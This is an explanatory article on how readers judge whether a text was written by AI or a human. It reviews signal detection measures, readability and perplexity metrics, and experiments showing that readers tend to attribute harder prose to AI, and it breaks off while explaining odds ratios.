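# How readers judge whether a text was written by AI or a human, and the part perceived complexity plays

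## Authorship beliefs and how they are measured

An authorship belief is a reader's judgment about whether a human or an AI wrote a text. It may be wrong, and most readers cannot check it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently in almost any style, and little online text carries a trustworthy record of who or what wrote it, so readers judge from the text itself. In several experiments, people have tended to attribute harder prose to AI and easier prose to humans, even when an AI wrote the easier version. The strength of this evidence depends partly on how researchers measure what readers believe.

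*From complexity to clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) asked 274 people in the United States to judge short, unsigned summaries of scientific papers. Each summary was written either by the paper's own authors for their journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, or by OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which worked from the paper's abstract and a prompt that followed the journal's guidance to authors. Markowitz told participants that they did not need to know the subject and should go by the writing. They rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that a human wrote the text and how far they agreed that AI did. They also rated how clear and how complex the text was, and how intelligent, credible and trustworthy the scientist behind it seemed.

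### Source, belief and opinion

The *actual source* of the summary is whoever or whatever wrote it, here GPT-4 or the scientists. The *stated source* is the author given by a label or an experimenter. Markowitz gave none, although a question like "How intelligent is the scientist who wrote this summary?" suggests a human author. The *authorship belief* is who or what the reader thinks wrote the text. The reader's *opinion* of the text is a judgement of how good, clear or credible it is, which a reader can form without thinking about the author.

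An experimenter can vary a text's actual and stated source independently, by crediting a machine's text to a human or the reverse. *Man vs. machine* (Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues, 2026) did this with research blogs in eleven countries. The effect of labels on readers is a separate question from how readers judge authorship, because a reader who trusts the label no longer guesses from the text.

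Some texts are also written partly by a human and partly by AI. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) gave 69 readers with machine-learning training three versions of research abstracts: the original, one that a language model wrote from the full paper, and one in which the model had reworked the original. The question "Human or AI?" has no correct answer for the reworked version. Akpinar and colleagues designed the study so that half the readers estimated how much the model had been involved and the other half were told.

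Outside the laboratory, people often mix beliefs about who wrote a text with opinions of its quality. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, analysed 863 critical reviews from a set of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that reviewers used "AI-generated" in two ways. Some meant it literally and pointed to evidence, such as an author who seemed not to exist or pages of pasted chatbot replies. Others used it as shorthand for generic, shallow writing. These reviewers may have no view about who wrote the book, so counting their reviews as authorship beliefs will overstate how many reviewers hold them.

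Confusing a text's actual source with the source readers believe it has can reverse a result. In *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), 153 people read justifications for decisions in various dilemmas, some written by humans and some by models of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, which was already old when the paper came out. Participants guessed the source of each justification and said whether they agreed with it. In the most harrowing dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, they agreed more with the models' justifications than with the humans'. But when the same answers were sorted by believed source, participants agreed less with the justifications they took to be AI-written. Both results hold because participants tended to think humans had written the justifications they found acceptable. Readers may reject an argument after deciding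 that a machine made it, or decide that a machine made it because they find the argument repellent. Asking the same reader both questions about the same text cannot show which came first.

### Three ways of asking

The simplest method shows readers one text and asks whether a human or an AI wrote it. This resembles ordinary reading, where people see one text at a time, with no matching version to compare it with. It also lets experimenters measure separately how often readers call human texts human and how often they call AI texts human, which shows whether readers lean towards one answer. But a reader who is 51% sure gives the same answer as one who is 99% sure, and readers can't answer that a person wrote the text with a machine's help.

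In a pair choice, the reader sees a human text and an AI text together and decides which is which. Comparison helps, and a general leaning towards "human" cannot distort the result because the reader must give exactly one text that answer. However, the reader must do so even when both texts look artificial. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges compared documents by writers who had seen a warning about AI detection with documents by writers who had not. Over 1,999 comparisons, they picked the warned writer's document as the human one 54% of the time. The warned writers therefore sounded somewhat more human than the others, but the method cannot show whether judges found either document convincing.

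When people are shown a human text and an AI text together, the wording of the question also affects their accuracy, even though identifying one text identifies the other. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed each of 3,824 people a single pair of answers to a question about a short story, one from a human and one from an OpenAI model. They asked some participants to find the AI's answer and others to find the human's. Those looking for the AI's answer were right more often.

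The remaining method is the agreement scale. Markowitz's two items read "This summary was written by a human" and "This summary was written by Artificial Intelligence". An unsure reader can answer near the middle, and because the items are separate, a reader who suspects a collaboration can agree with both. Scales also pick up small shifts in belief that a yes-or-no verdict would miss. In Markowitz's experiment with the 274 readers, every average on these items fell between 3.68 and 4.80, close to the midpoint of 4. An average near the midpoint could mean that most readers were unsure or that confident readers disagreed, so the difference between the ratings of two versions of a text is more informative than either average alone.

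Averages over few judgements have a similar weakness. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) had participants use sliding scales to rate whether a news article came from a human or a machine and, separately, whether it was legitimate or fake. Separate scales are a good choice because "fake" and "machine-written" are easy to confuse. The source ratings showed no reliable difference between human and machine articles, but the 1,054 participants gave only 2,318 judgements, about two each, which is far too few to tell whether any individual could tell them apart. *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?* (Farrell, 2026) asked 69 translators to rate three Italian short stories, two of them by ChatGPT-4o. The average was also inconclusive, but 16.2% of the translators distinguished the ChatGPT stories from the human one.

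All three methods are limited because asking people whether AI wrote a text makes them think about AI. Dibia analysed critical reviews whose writers had not been asked about AI, and found that 4.4% of the reviews alleged AI authorship.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024), in *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, used the single-text question on a large scale. Participants aged 18 to 34 and living in the United States each read 96 short news and science items of about 50 words. Half came from the social media accounts of news organisations, journals and science blogs. ChatGPT 3.5 wrote the rest from prompts specifying a topic and length. Chein and colleagues excluded seven people who pressed the same button on more than 90% of trials, which left 187 readers.

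These readers were right 57% of the time overall, about 61% for human texts and 53% for AI texts. The following table is based on these rates.

| Actual source | Reader answers "human" | Reader answers "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 61% | 39% |
| AI | 47% | 53% |

Percent correct mixes two things, sensitivity and response bias. *Sensitivity* is how well a reader tells AI text from human text, whichever answer the reader favours. *Response bias* is the tendency to give one answer regardless of the text. A reader who answers "human" for all 96 texts, half of them written by AI, gets every human text right and every AI text wrong, and so scores 50%. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains this problem and how signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, separates the two. One of its examples is a jury, where instructions about reasonable doubt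 change how readily jurors convict but not how well they tell the guilty from the innocent.

Applied to authorship, signal detection theory assumes that each text gives the reader an impression of how human it seems. These impressions vary, but if the reader has any skill, human texts seem more human on average than AI texts. The reader sets a threshold and answers "human" whenever the impression exceeds it. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average impressions from human and AI texts, in standard deviations. Moving the threshold changes how often the reader answers "human" but does not change d′.

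Nobody can observe the impressions, but the table is enough to estimate the distance. Let H be the share of human texts that readers call human and F the share of AI texts that they call human. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from its centre. Here H is 0.61 and F is 0.47, so d′ = 0.279 − (−0.075), or about 0.35. Chein and colleagues reported 0.40. They computed d′ for each reader and then averaged, and because z is not a straight line this need not match a calculation from the averaged rates. The bias comes from the same two numbers. Stanislaw and Todorov measure it as c, the distance of the threshold from the neutral point, which equals −½ [z(H) + z(F)]. That works out at about −0.10, a slight lean towards "human".

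A d′ of zero means that human and AI texts give the reader the same distribution of impressions, so the reader's answers carry no information about the actual source, whatever threshold the reader uses. Chein's 0.40 is not far above that. Given one human text and one AI text chosen at random, a reader with that d′ would find the human text more human about 61% of the time, compared with 50% at zero. A reader who got 84% of each kind right would have a d′ of about 2. These figures assume that impressions of both kinds of text follow normal curves with equal spread. Stanislaw and Todorov note that this assumption cannot be tested with single-text verdicts.

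Participants in Chein's study judged single texts correctly 57% of the time. After each verdict, they saw two comments on the topic, one human and one from ChatGPT, and picked the human one 78% of the time. Most of the gain probably came from the material, since social media comments have a style that ChatGPT 3.5 may have imitated badly. Seeing two comments side by side should explain only a small part of it, because signal detection theory predicts that comparison alone would raise the accuracy of readers with a d′ of 0.40 to only about 61%.

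Readers also varied widely in skill, with a standard deviation in d′ of 0.56, larger than the average. The best tenth were right more than 70% of the time, each with a d′ above 1. Readers did better on general news (d′ of 0.54) than on science (0.21), which matters for experiments like Markowitz's that use scientific summaries.

Chein and colleagues also asked participants how likely they were to share each item, and participants gave higher ratings to items they thought were human-written. AI items they mistook for human averaged 38.4, at least as high as the 36.7 for human items they identified correctly.

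These results are now history in one respect. The paper dates from April 2024 and its AI texts from ChatGPT 3.5, and Chein and colleagues themselves expected better models to make the task harder. Zhao and colleagues found that this had happened between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Human d′ fell from 1.36 to 0.77 when participants looked for the AI's answer, and from 1.10 to 0.27 when they looked for the human's. (A pair choice gives values about 1.4 times those the same reader would get from single texts, so none of these belongs directly beside Chein's 0.40.)

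Accuracy varies between readers. The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes a study in which 17 members of medical school admissions committees identified the authorship of personal statements with 56% accuracy, and another in which two raters of physical therapy applications reached 97% and 99%. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), these frequent users accurately identified whether short nonfiction articles were written by AI or a human.

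### Why 50% correct is not guessing

Readers whose accuracy is near 50% may be following a consistent rule rather than guessing. Suppose they judge a hundred summaries, fifty by humans and fifty by an AI, with twenty-five in each group hard to read, and every reader calls the hard ones AI and the easy ones human. Each reader is then right about twenty-five human summaries and twenty-five AI ones, which gives an accuracy of 50% and a d′ of zero. Yet all the readers give the same answers, and anyone who knew which summaries were hard could predict them. If thirty-five of the human summaries and only fifteen of the AI ones were hard, accuracy would fall to 30%, even though the readers would be basing their beliefs on the same rule.

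In Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, people judged online self-descriptions with 50 to 52% accuracy, but they agreed with one another slightly more often than chance would predict. So a test of whether a text's difficulty affects beliefs about its authorship has to compare readers' answers about harder and easier texts, rather than measure how often those answers are right.

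Poor accuracy also leaves open whether the texts themselves differ. Zhao and colleagues tested this by fitting a statistical model to a dozen features of the answers in their experiment, including length, punctuation and typing errors. The model separated human from GPT-5 answers with 92.5% accuracy, so the answers did differ in ways that most readers were not using. Readers still relied a good deal on length, which had been a good sign of GPT-4, but GPT-5's answers were no longer reliably longer than people's. Zhao and colleagues suspect that readers had learned to judge by length from older models and had not adjusted. When looking for the AI's answer, participants who often used chatbots relied on punctuation and typing errors instead.

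## What complexity means, and whether AI text is simpler than human text

Length helped readers spot GPT-4's answers but not GPT-5's. A *cue* is a feature of a text that readers treat as a sign of its author, and *cue validity* is how well the cue actually separates AI text from human text. Difficulty is harder to check as a cue than length because people mean several things by it. *Measured complexity* is difficulty that a program computes from the text, for example from the length of its words and sentences. *Predictability* is how well a language model can guess each word from the words before it. *Perceived complexity* is how difficult a reader says the text is. The same passage can be difficult by one of these standards and easy by another.

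### Counting words and syllables

The best-known measure is Flesch Reading Ease, which dates from 1948:

Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Higher scores mean easier text. *Generative AI in Heritage Practice* (2025), a paper on making guidance about historic sites easier to read, gives 50 to 60 as the standard range and 0 to 30 as the range for scientific writing.

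Here are a plain and an ornate sentence with the same meaning:

- Doctors found that the new drug made patients sleep better.
- Physicians ascertained that the novel medication improved patients' nocturnal repose.

Both sentences have ten words, so both lose 10.15 points for sentence length. The plain one has 13 syllables, or 1.3 per word, and loses another 109.98 points for them, which leaves a score of 86.7. The ornate one has 23 syllables, loses 194.58 points for them and scores 2.1. A related formula, the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level, weights the same two averages differently (0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59) to estimate the years of American schooling a reader needs. It gives about 4 for the plain sentence and 15 for the ornate one.

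Both formulas use only counts, so the plain sentence still scores 86.7 with its words in reverse order. "The spin of a quark is one half" scores 114, above the top of the usual scale, though few people without some knowledge of physics could say what it means.

Short texts are also a problem because a single long word can shift the result. *CANVAS* (2026), a comparison of AI systems that write captions for art, warns that the Flesch score is coarse for texts of two or three sentences. When its researchers recomputed the scores of 150 texts with an archived version of their own script, 18 changed because of how the script handled apostrophes, one of them by 6.72 points. Such errors should mostly cancel out over hundreds of texts, but they could decide which of two short summaries looks harder.

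### Predictability

Researchers usually express predictability as *perplexity*. A language model assigns a probability to each word of a text, given the words before it. Perplexity is 1 divided by the Nth root of the product of these probabilities, where N is the number of words. If a model gives the four words of a sentence the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, the fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. This means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. According to *Supervised and Unsupervised Neural Approaches to Text Readability* (2019), a low perplexity means that the text is predictable and resembles the material on which the model was trained.

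Perplexity is only a partial measure of how hard a text is to read. Unexpected words raise perplexity and take readers more effort, but *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (Thieffry and Martinc, 2026) points out that perplexity does not rise steadily as texts get harder. Texts simplified by restricting the vocabulary can have a higher perplexity than advanced academic prose, because they look unlike most of what a model trained on.

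Language models that are better at predicting text are not necessarily better at predicting how people read it. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) compared the average unexpectedness of the words in a sentence with readers' eye movements. After controlling for content, it found that models with higher perplexity, which are worse at predicting text, were moderately better at predicting how long readers looked at a sentence and how many words they skipped.

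### What readers find hard

Researchers have to measure perceived complexity by asking readers to rate a text, as Markowitz did. These ratings draw on *processing fluency*, which is how easy a text feels to take in. Readers experience fluency as they read, and judge complexity when asked. Texts that feel easy to read are usually rated as less complex, though a reader can get through a familiar kind of legal notice easily and still call it complex. Over several decades, psychologists have found that people use feelings like fluency as information and tend to prefer things that are easy to process. Fluency also depends on the reader. A chemist may easily read an abstract that a historian struggles with, even though its Flesch score is the same for both.

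Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025), in *Readability Reconsidered*, looked at what people mean when they call a text hard. They used 897 GPT-4 answers to "why" questions, which people had sorted into elementary, high school and graduate levels, giving their reasons. Two of the researchers classified the reasons for 90 of these answers. Wording came up most often, and readability formulas capture that to some extent. But people also justified the higher levels by where a topic belongs in the school curriculum, and the elementary level by the use of examples and analogies, neither of which has a fixed relation to the number of syllables.

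Belem and colleagues then checked the formulas against human difficulty levels in five collections of texts. Ignoring the sign, Flesch Reading Ease had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 0 is no relation and 1 a perfect one) of 0.32 to 0.58 with the human levels. At 0.32, the formula and the people put roughly seven in ten pairs of texts in the same order, compared with five in ten by chance. That weakest result came from short summaries of scientific papers, which are also what Markowitz's participants read. Language models simply asked to rate the difficulty agreed better with people, at 0.49 to 0.73.

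*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) found even less agreement. Six of the eight formulas it tested had correlations below 0.3 with human ratings. In one example, readers gave a summary 4.05 out of 5 for readability while most of the formulas put it at college level or above, probably because it contained terms like "acute respiratory distress syndrome". Without reader ratings, a higher Flesch score for AI text is therefore not enough to show that readers find it easier.

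### Scientists, GPT-4 and the lay summary

Markowitz wanted a broader measure of simple writing than Flesch alone and combined three. The first ingredient is the share of common words, meaning words in the dictionary of a text-analysis program called LIWC, so that "job" counts as simpler than "occupation". To this he added the Flesch score. The remaining ingredient is analytic style, which Markowitz calculates from small grammatical words: articles plus prepositions, minus pronouns, auxiliary verbs, adverbs, conjunctions and negations. Formal prose scores high on it and storytelling scores low. Since the three have different scales, he standardised each, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Then

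simplicity = common words + readability − analytic style.

A summary scores 2 if it is one standard deviation above average in common words, average in readability and one standard deviation below average in analytic style. The score is relative only to other texts in the same collection.

His first analysis, which involved no AI text, compared two summaries of each of 34,584 papers in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The journal asks authors for a technical abstract and a short "significance statement" for readers outside the field. The lay summaries were simpler, but only by 0.31 standard deviations (Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between averages in the same way as d′). If the scores roughly follow normal curves, a randomly chosen lay summary will be simpler than a randomly chosen abstract about 59% of the time. The lay summaries and abstracts had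 almost identical Flesch scores, at 12.96 and 12.49. In the lay summaries, the scientists used slightly more common words and a slightly less formal style, but hardly shortened their words and sentences.

He then gave GPT-4 a random 800 of the abstracts and compared its summaries with the authors' own.

| Measure | Authors' summaries | GPT-4's summaries | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | 69.84% | 75.53% | 0.87 |
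| Flesch Reading Ease | 12.86 | 17.59 | 0.37 |
| Analytic style | 92.32 | 92.73 | 0.06 (not reliable) |
| Simplicity index | | | 0.58 |

An index difference of 0.58 means that GPT-4's summary would be simpler in about 66 of 100 random pairs. Most of the difference comes from vocabulary. The result held after controlling for the papers' subject matter, except that GPT-4's style was then more analytic, which counts against simplicity.

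Markowitz's comparison measured how GPT-4 follows a request to simplify, not whether it writes simply by default. The prompt told it to write for an undergraduate-educated scientist from another specialty and to avoid numbers, measurements and acronyms unless necessary. Leaving out acronyms raises the share of common words, since acronyms aren't everyday words. GPT-4 also worked from the abstract alone, while the scientists it was compared with had a whole paper's worth of detail they may have been reluctant to leave out. Judging by the 34,584 papers, scientists barely follow the request to simplify. A Flesch score of 17.59 is still well within the scientific range. For his experiments with readers, Markowitz picked the pairs with the largest gaps in common words, and readers perceived a large difference. In the first experiment, they rated GPT-4's versions about 1.5 points less complex on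 a seven-point scale.

### Other genres, other prompts

Outside scientific summaries, some studies find AI text simpler than human text and others find it more complex. Alsadhan (2026), in *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, had six models write tweets that conveyed an emotion without naming it, and compared them with collections of short human texts. All six wrote more simply than the humans did. The Dale-Chall score, which rests mainly on the share of unfamiliar words, was 8.5 for the human texts and between 0.6 and 5.3 for the models. Some of this difference may be an artefact of the method, because the prompt asked for general, everyday topics while the human writers chose their own. People also leave out full stops when they post online, so a formula treats several sentences as one long one.

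Others have found AI text harder to read. *Differentiating Between Human-Written and AI-Generated Texts Using Automatically Extracted Linguistic Features* (Georgiou, 2024) compared five essays that professional English teachers wrote for a language exam with five that GPT-4 wrote on the same tasks. The AI essays were much harder to read and had about 146 difficult words each, against 96 in the teachers' essays. The sample was very small, and GPT-4 had been prompted to write academic English at a high exam grade.

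In *LLM-Generated Negative News Headlines Dataset* (2025), AI-written headlines had a grade level of 12.78 and real ones 9.65. The AI headlines were also shorter, so longer words must explain the difference. *When Students Write with AI* (2026) measured three samples of AI-assisted student writing in engineering, which scored between 16.1 and 22.3 on the Flesch scale, and three expert papers from before generative AI, one of which scored 38.1. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of AI, because it has only three texts on each side and compares students with experts.

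Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) write in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* that AI text tends to be less readable than human text. One of the two studies they cite for this is an analysis of hotel reviews by Markowitz and two colleagues, so Markowitz has published results on both sides of the question.

GPT-4 wrote the AI versions of both the essays and the PNAS summaries. Its average Flesch score was 17.6 for the summaries and 28.4 for the essays, a difference of about 11 points. The human averages, 12.9 and 55.4, differed by more than 42 points. GPT-4's writing looks simpler than the research scientists' and more difficult than the English teachers'.

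The choice of model also affects complexity. *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2025) compared high-school physics lessons from several chatbots. ChatGPT's plans averaged a grade level of 10.86 and Claude's 19.89, which is postgraduate reading. The prompt templates it tested made little difference, perhaps because they arranged the same request in different ways. None was meant to change the level of difficulty, as a request for "academic English" is.

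The difference in reading difficulty between AI and human text mostly shrinks when the model imitates a particular person. For *Decoding AI Authorship*, Alsadhan (2026) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for poems in the style of Walt Whitman and William Wordsworth and tweets in the style of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, then compared them with the originals. By Flesch Reading Ease, the imitations were reliably easier in five of the twelve comparisons, reliably harder in two and no different in five. Readability formulas sometimes gave conflicting results. Claude's Obama tweets were easier than the real ones by Flesch Reading Ease (57.9 against 51.9) but harder by the Gunning fog index (13.0 against 10.0), which is based on sentence length and complex words.

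The table gives Flesch scores from the studies that report them for both AI and human text. The researchers used different software and some report medians, so scores are best compared within a row.

| Study | Texts | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markowitz | Lay summaries of scientific papers | 12.9 | 17.6 |
| Georgiou | Exam essays | 55.4 | 28.4 |
| Alsadhan | Short texts expressing emotions | 72.1 | 78.6 to 92.2 |
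| Alsadhan | Poems, Whitman | 52.6 | 47.3 to 61.8 |
| Alsadhan | Poems, Wordsworth | 68.1 | 54.2 to 72.0 |
| Alsadhan | Tweets, Trump | 66.7 | 64.4 to 65.7 |
| Alsadhan | Tweets, Obama | 51.9 | 49.8 to 57.9 |

The imitations differed from the originals more consistently in how widely their Flesch scores varied. The AI texts' scores varied less than the human ones in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The middle half of Whitman's poems covered 55 points, compared with 15 for Claude's imitations of them. In a collection like this, a very hard or very easy text is more likely to be human, so a reader who looks only for difficulty will miss the very easy human texts.

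### What difficulty is worth as a cue

A reader who always guessed that the harder of two texts was the AI's would do better than chance on Georgiou's essays. On Markowitz's 800 pairs of summaries, the same reader would be right only about 34 times in 100, which is worse than chance, if the simplicity index is a fair guide to what feels hard. Difficulty has some validity as a cue in both cases, but greater difficulty suggests AI in the essays and a human in the summaries. To know which it suggests for a given text, a reader would need to know the genre, the model, the prompt and how humans in that genre usually write. People who come across an unsigned text online seldom know the model or the prompt.

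Larger comparisons suggest that readability does little to distinguish AI text from human text once genres and models are mixed. In *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 284 features of texts by humans and by 30 language models in ten domains, from news to short stories. They then removed one group of features at a time. Removing the readability group (Flesch Reading Ease and the number of syllables) changed the classifier's score (macro F1, where 1 is perfect) from 0.832 to 0.833, and from 0.811 to 0.810 on unfamiliar domains and models, including GPT-5.6. Removing the three measures of lexical richness, such as the number of different words relative to the total, cut the same scores to 0.689 and 0.575.

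That does not quite prove that readability is useless, because the classifier still had the number of sentences and the number of long words, from which it could recover much of what Flesch captures. All the AI texts also continued the first 30 words of a human text, which probably made them closer to the human text in difficulty. But if harder text were a dependable sign of AI or of human writing, the readability group should have made some visible difference.

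Some software still relies on this cue. *NotAI.AI* (2026), a detector that explains its verdicts to users, counts a Flesch score below about 61 as evidence of AI and a score between about 65 and 83 as evidence of a human, which is roughly the rule Markowitz's readers seem to have followed. By that rule, the average PNAS summary would count as evidence of AI whether a scientist or GPT-4 wrote it. The average tweet-length text from Jais, one of Alsadhan's six models, scored 78.6 and would count as evidence of a human. The designers tell the system, though, to describe such evidence as an influence on this detector and never as proof of authorship.

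### When software and readers disagree

Many detectors use predictability instead. A language model writes by choosing words that are probable in context, so its text should be more predictable than a person's. GLTR, one of the systems that El Attar and colleagues used for comparison, counts how many of a text's words are among the 10, 100 and 1,000 that the older model GPT-2 ranks as most likely to come next. The more high-ranked words a text contains, the more it looks machine-written.

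Alsadhan's imitations mostly fit this reasoning. In ten of the twelve comparisons, the AI text had reliably lower perplexity than the original, again measured with GPT-2. The two exceptions were Claude's poems, which were as unpredictable as Whitman's and Wordsworth's. The difference was largest for the Obama tweets, with a median perplexity of 63.8 for the real ones and 17.9 for Claude's. Claude's tweets were also easier to read than Obama's by Flesch Reading Ease. A program that looks for low perplexity would therefore tend to call Claude's tweets AI, while a reader who associates easy prose with people would tend to call them human.

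A text can be hard to read whether or not it is surprising, so a reader who takes difficulty as a sign of AI and a program that takes predictability as one can give different results. The table shows the four possible combinations of difficulty and predictability.

| | Predictable wording | Unpredictable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to read | Reader: AI. Program: AI | Reader: AI. Program: human |
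| Easy to read | Reader: human. Program: AI | Reader: human. Program: human |

A scientist's summary full of gene names and unusual compounds belongs at the top right, because its rare words slow a lay reader down and make the text hard for a language model to predict. GPT-4's version of the same summary, in common words and familiar phrases, probably belongs at the bottom left. This is a prediction, since Markowitz did not compute perplexity for his texts. If it holds, the program would identify the source of both summaries correctly, while the reader would misjudge both.

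The program can also be wrong. Thieffry and Martinc's point about restricted vocabulary means that a heavily simplified text can be easy for people to read and still have high perplexity, so a program might attribute a machine's simplification to a human. Boilerplate causes a different error. The terms and conditions of a phone contract are tiring to read, but nearly every phrase in them appears many times in a language model's training data. The reader and the program would both classify the contract as AI-written, and both would be wrong if a lawyer drafted it.

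## Experiments in which harder text was taken for AI

Most of the evidence that readers think hard text is by AI and easy text is by a human comes from three studies, which used scientific summaries, online profiles and Czech texts of many kinds. In all three, the AI text was on average easier to read than the human text, so readers who judged this way tended to get the author wrong.

### Scientific summaries

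Markowitz ran two experiments with readers. In one, the 274 people described earlier each read summaries of three papers from a pool of five. For each paper, they saw either the scientists' summary or GPT-4's, chosen at random. In the other, 250 more Americans each read five summaries from a pool of twenty papers. The table gives the average ratings on the seven-point scales.

| Rating | Five papers: GPT-4 | Five papers: scientists | Twenty papers: GPT-4 | Twenty papers: scientists |
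|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human wrote it | 4.80 | 4.29 | 4.58 | 4.27 |
| AI wrote it | 3.68 | 4.10 | 3.90 | 4.08 |
| Scientist is credible | 4.72 | 4.47 | 4.81 | 4.73 |
| Scientist is trustworthy | 4.70 | 4.42 | 4.71 | 4.64 |
| Scientist is intelligent | 5.00 | 5.15 | 5.07 | 5.24 |

In the five-paper experiment, when GPT-4 had written the summary, readers agreed 0.51 points more strongly that a human wrote it and 0.42 points less strongly that AI wrote it. With twenty papers, the differences shrank to 0.31 and 0.18, but both were still statistically reliable.

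These effects are modest. The version people read accounted for 3.3% of the variation in the "human" ratings with five papers and 1.2% with twenty, which implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Someone who read a GPT-4 summary would therefore give a higher "human" rating than someone who read a scientists' summary about 60 times in 100 with five papers and 56 times in 100 with twenty, compared with 50 if the version had no effect.

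Readers were roughly undecided about who wrote the scientists' complex summaries. On average, they agreed slightly more that the author was human (4.29) than that it was AI (4.10). For GPT-4's simple summaries, they favoured a human author by more than a point.

The effect probably shrank because Markowitz had picked the pairs with the largest gaps in common words, so a set of twenty had to include less extreme pairs than a set of five. In one of the five pairs, according to the Markowitz preprint, 79.31% of the words in GPT-4's summary were common, against 48.65% in the scientists' summary, a gap more than five times the average across all 800 pairs. The difference in perceived complexity fell from 1.50 points with five pairs to 1.10 with twenty. In both experiments, one point of perceived complexity went with a difference of about 0.3 points in the "human" rating. If that ratio holds more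 widely, an ordinary pair of summaries would produce a smaller effect than either experiment found.

Readers' opinions of the scientists varied more between the two experiments than their beliefs about authorship did. In the experiment with five papers, readers of GPT-4's summaries found the scientist more credible and trustworthy. In the experiment with twenty papers, neither difference was reliable. In both experiments, readers thought the scientist behind the complex summary was slightly more intelligent, even though they were more likely to suspect that AI had written it.

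In the preprint, Markowitz found that the differences in the five-paper experiment remained after he controlled for the authorship ratings. This suggests that readers' belief that a human had written GPT-4's summaries was not the only reason they found them credible.

The twenty-paper experiment also tested how well people understood the studies. Google's chatbot Gemini wrote a multiple-choice question for each pair of summaries, answerable from either version. Readers then described the study in their own words, on a separate page so that they could not copy. GPT-4o and GPT-4 graded these descriptions for accuracy without knowing which version the person had read. The average grade was 0.92 for people who had read GPT-4's summaries and 0.72 for those who had read the scientists', a very reliable difference. The multiple-choice results work out at about 65% and 60% correct, which is not a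 reliable difference.

The grading is a weak point because the models that graded the answers came from the same family as the one that wrote the simple summaries. Readers may repeat some of GPT-4's wording after reading it, and GPT-4 may give higher grades to answers in that style. Still, the grades and readers' own reports that they understood the simple versions much better together suggest that the complex versions were harder to follow.

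A more serious problem for the link between difficulty and authorship beliefs is that GPT-4 wrote every simple summary in these experiments and scientists wrote every complex one, so the two versions differed in much more than difficulty. The prompt discouraged acronyms, for example, and GPT-4 may also have chosen different details to mention. Readers could have suspected AI because a passage was full of abbreviations or its details seemed oddly chosen, not because it was hard to read. Markowitz's instruction to go by the writing may also have made participants pay more attention to the prose than they usually would.

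### Online profiles

Jakesch and colleagues used much easier texts: self-descriptions from Airbnb hosts, users of the dating site OkCupid and freelancers on the job site Guru. The average Flesch score of the human and AI profiles together was 70, compared with about 13 for the scientists' summaries. OpenAI's GPT-2 wrote the AI profiles for Airbnb and GPT-3 wrote the others, after further training on tens of thousands of real profiles from each site. Both models are now outdated. Because they had been trained to imitate ordinary users, their profiles probably had little of the polish that people associate with chatbots.

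In six experiments by Jakesch and colleagues, 4,600 people judged 7,600 profiles. Each person saw 12 or 16 profiles, half of them written by AI, and rated each on a five-point scale from "definitely AI-generated" to "definitely human-written". The researchers counted "not sure" and the two AI answers as suspicion, and found that readers suspected AI in 46.2% of cases. Accuracy stayed close to chance even when the researchers offered a bonus for good performance (51.6%) or told people after each profile whether they had been right (51.2%).

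The researchers then measured about 180 features of the profiles and checked which ones correlated with readers' suspicion of AI and which with actual AI authorship. Their supplement reports each correlation on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. The table shows the features related to difficulty.

| Feature of the profile | Correlation with readers suspecting AI | Correlation with AI having written it |
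|---|---|---|
| Average word length | 0.142 | −0.157 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | −0.119 | 0.129 |
| Common words (LIWC dictionary) | −0.092 | 0.164 |
| Analytic style | 0.098 | −0.051 |
| Share of rare words | 0.069 | −0.223 |
| Share of rare word pairs | 0.082 | −0.207 |
| Average sentence length | 0.010 | −0.066 |

In every row the two correlations have opposite signs. Readers were more suspicious of profiles with long words, rare words and a formal style, but these features were more common in human profiles. The table includes all three components of Markowitz's simplicity index, and the results for each match the direction he found in his experiments, although the texts here were far easier and the AI models older.

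Sentence length hardly affected readers' beliefs about who wrote a text, so difficulty mattered mainly through word choice. These readers tended to treat rare word pairs as a sign of AI, whereas a detector that looks for predictable text would tend to count them as human.

These correlations are all weak: a correlation of 0.12 accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in suspicion. The correlations also pool the three sites. Freelancers probably use longer words than people looking for a date, so if readers were more suspicious of job profiles in general, the pooled correlations would partly reflect that.

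Jakesch and colleagues put the 15 most informative features into one statistical model of readers' suspicion, and the same 15 into a model of actual AI authorship, to see which mattered when considered together. The results are *odds ratios*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 75% means odds of 3. An odds ratio above 1 means the odds go up with the feature, and one below 1 means they go down.

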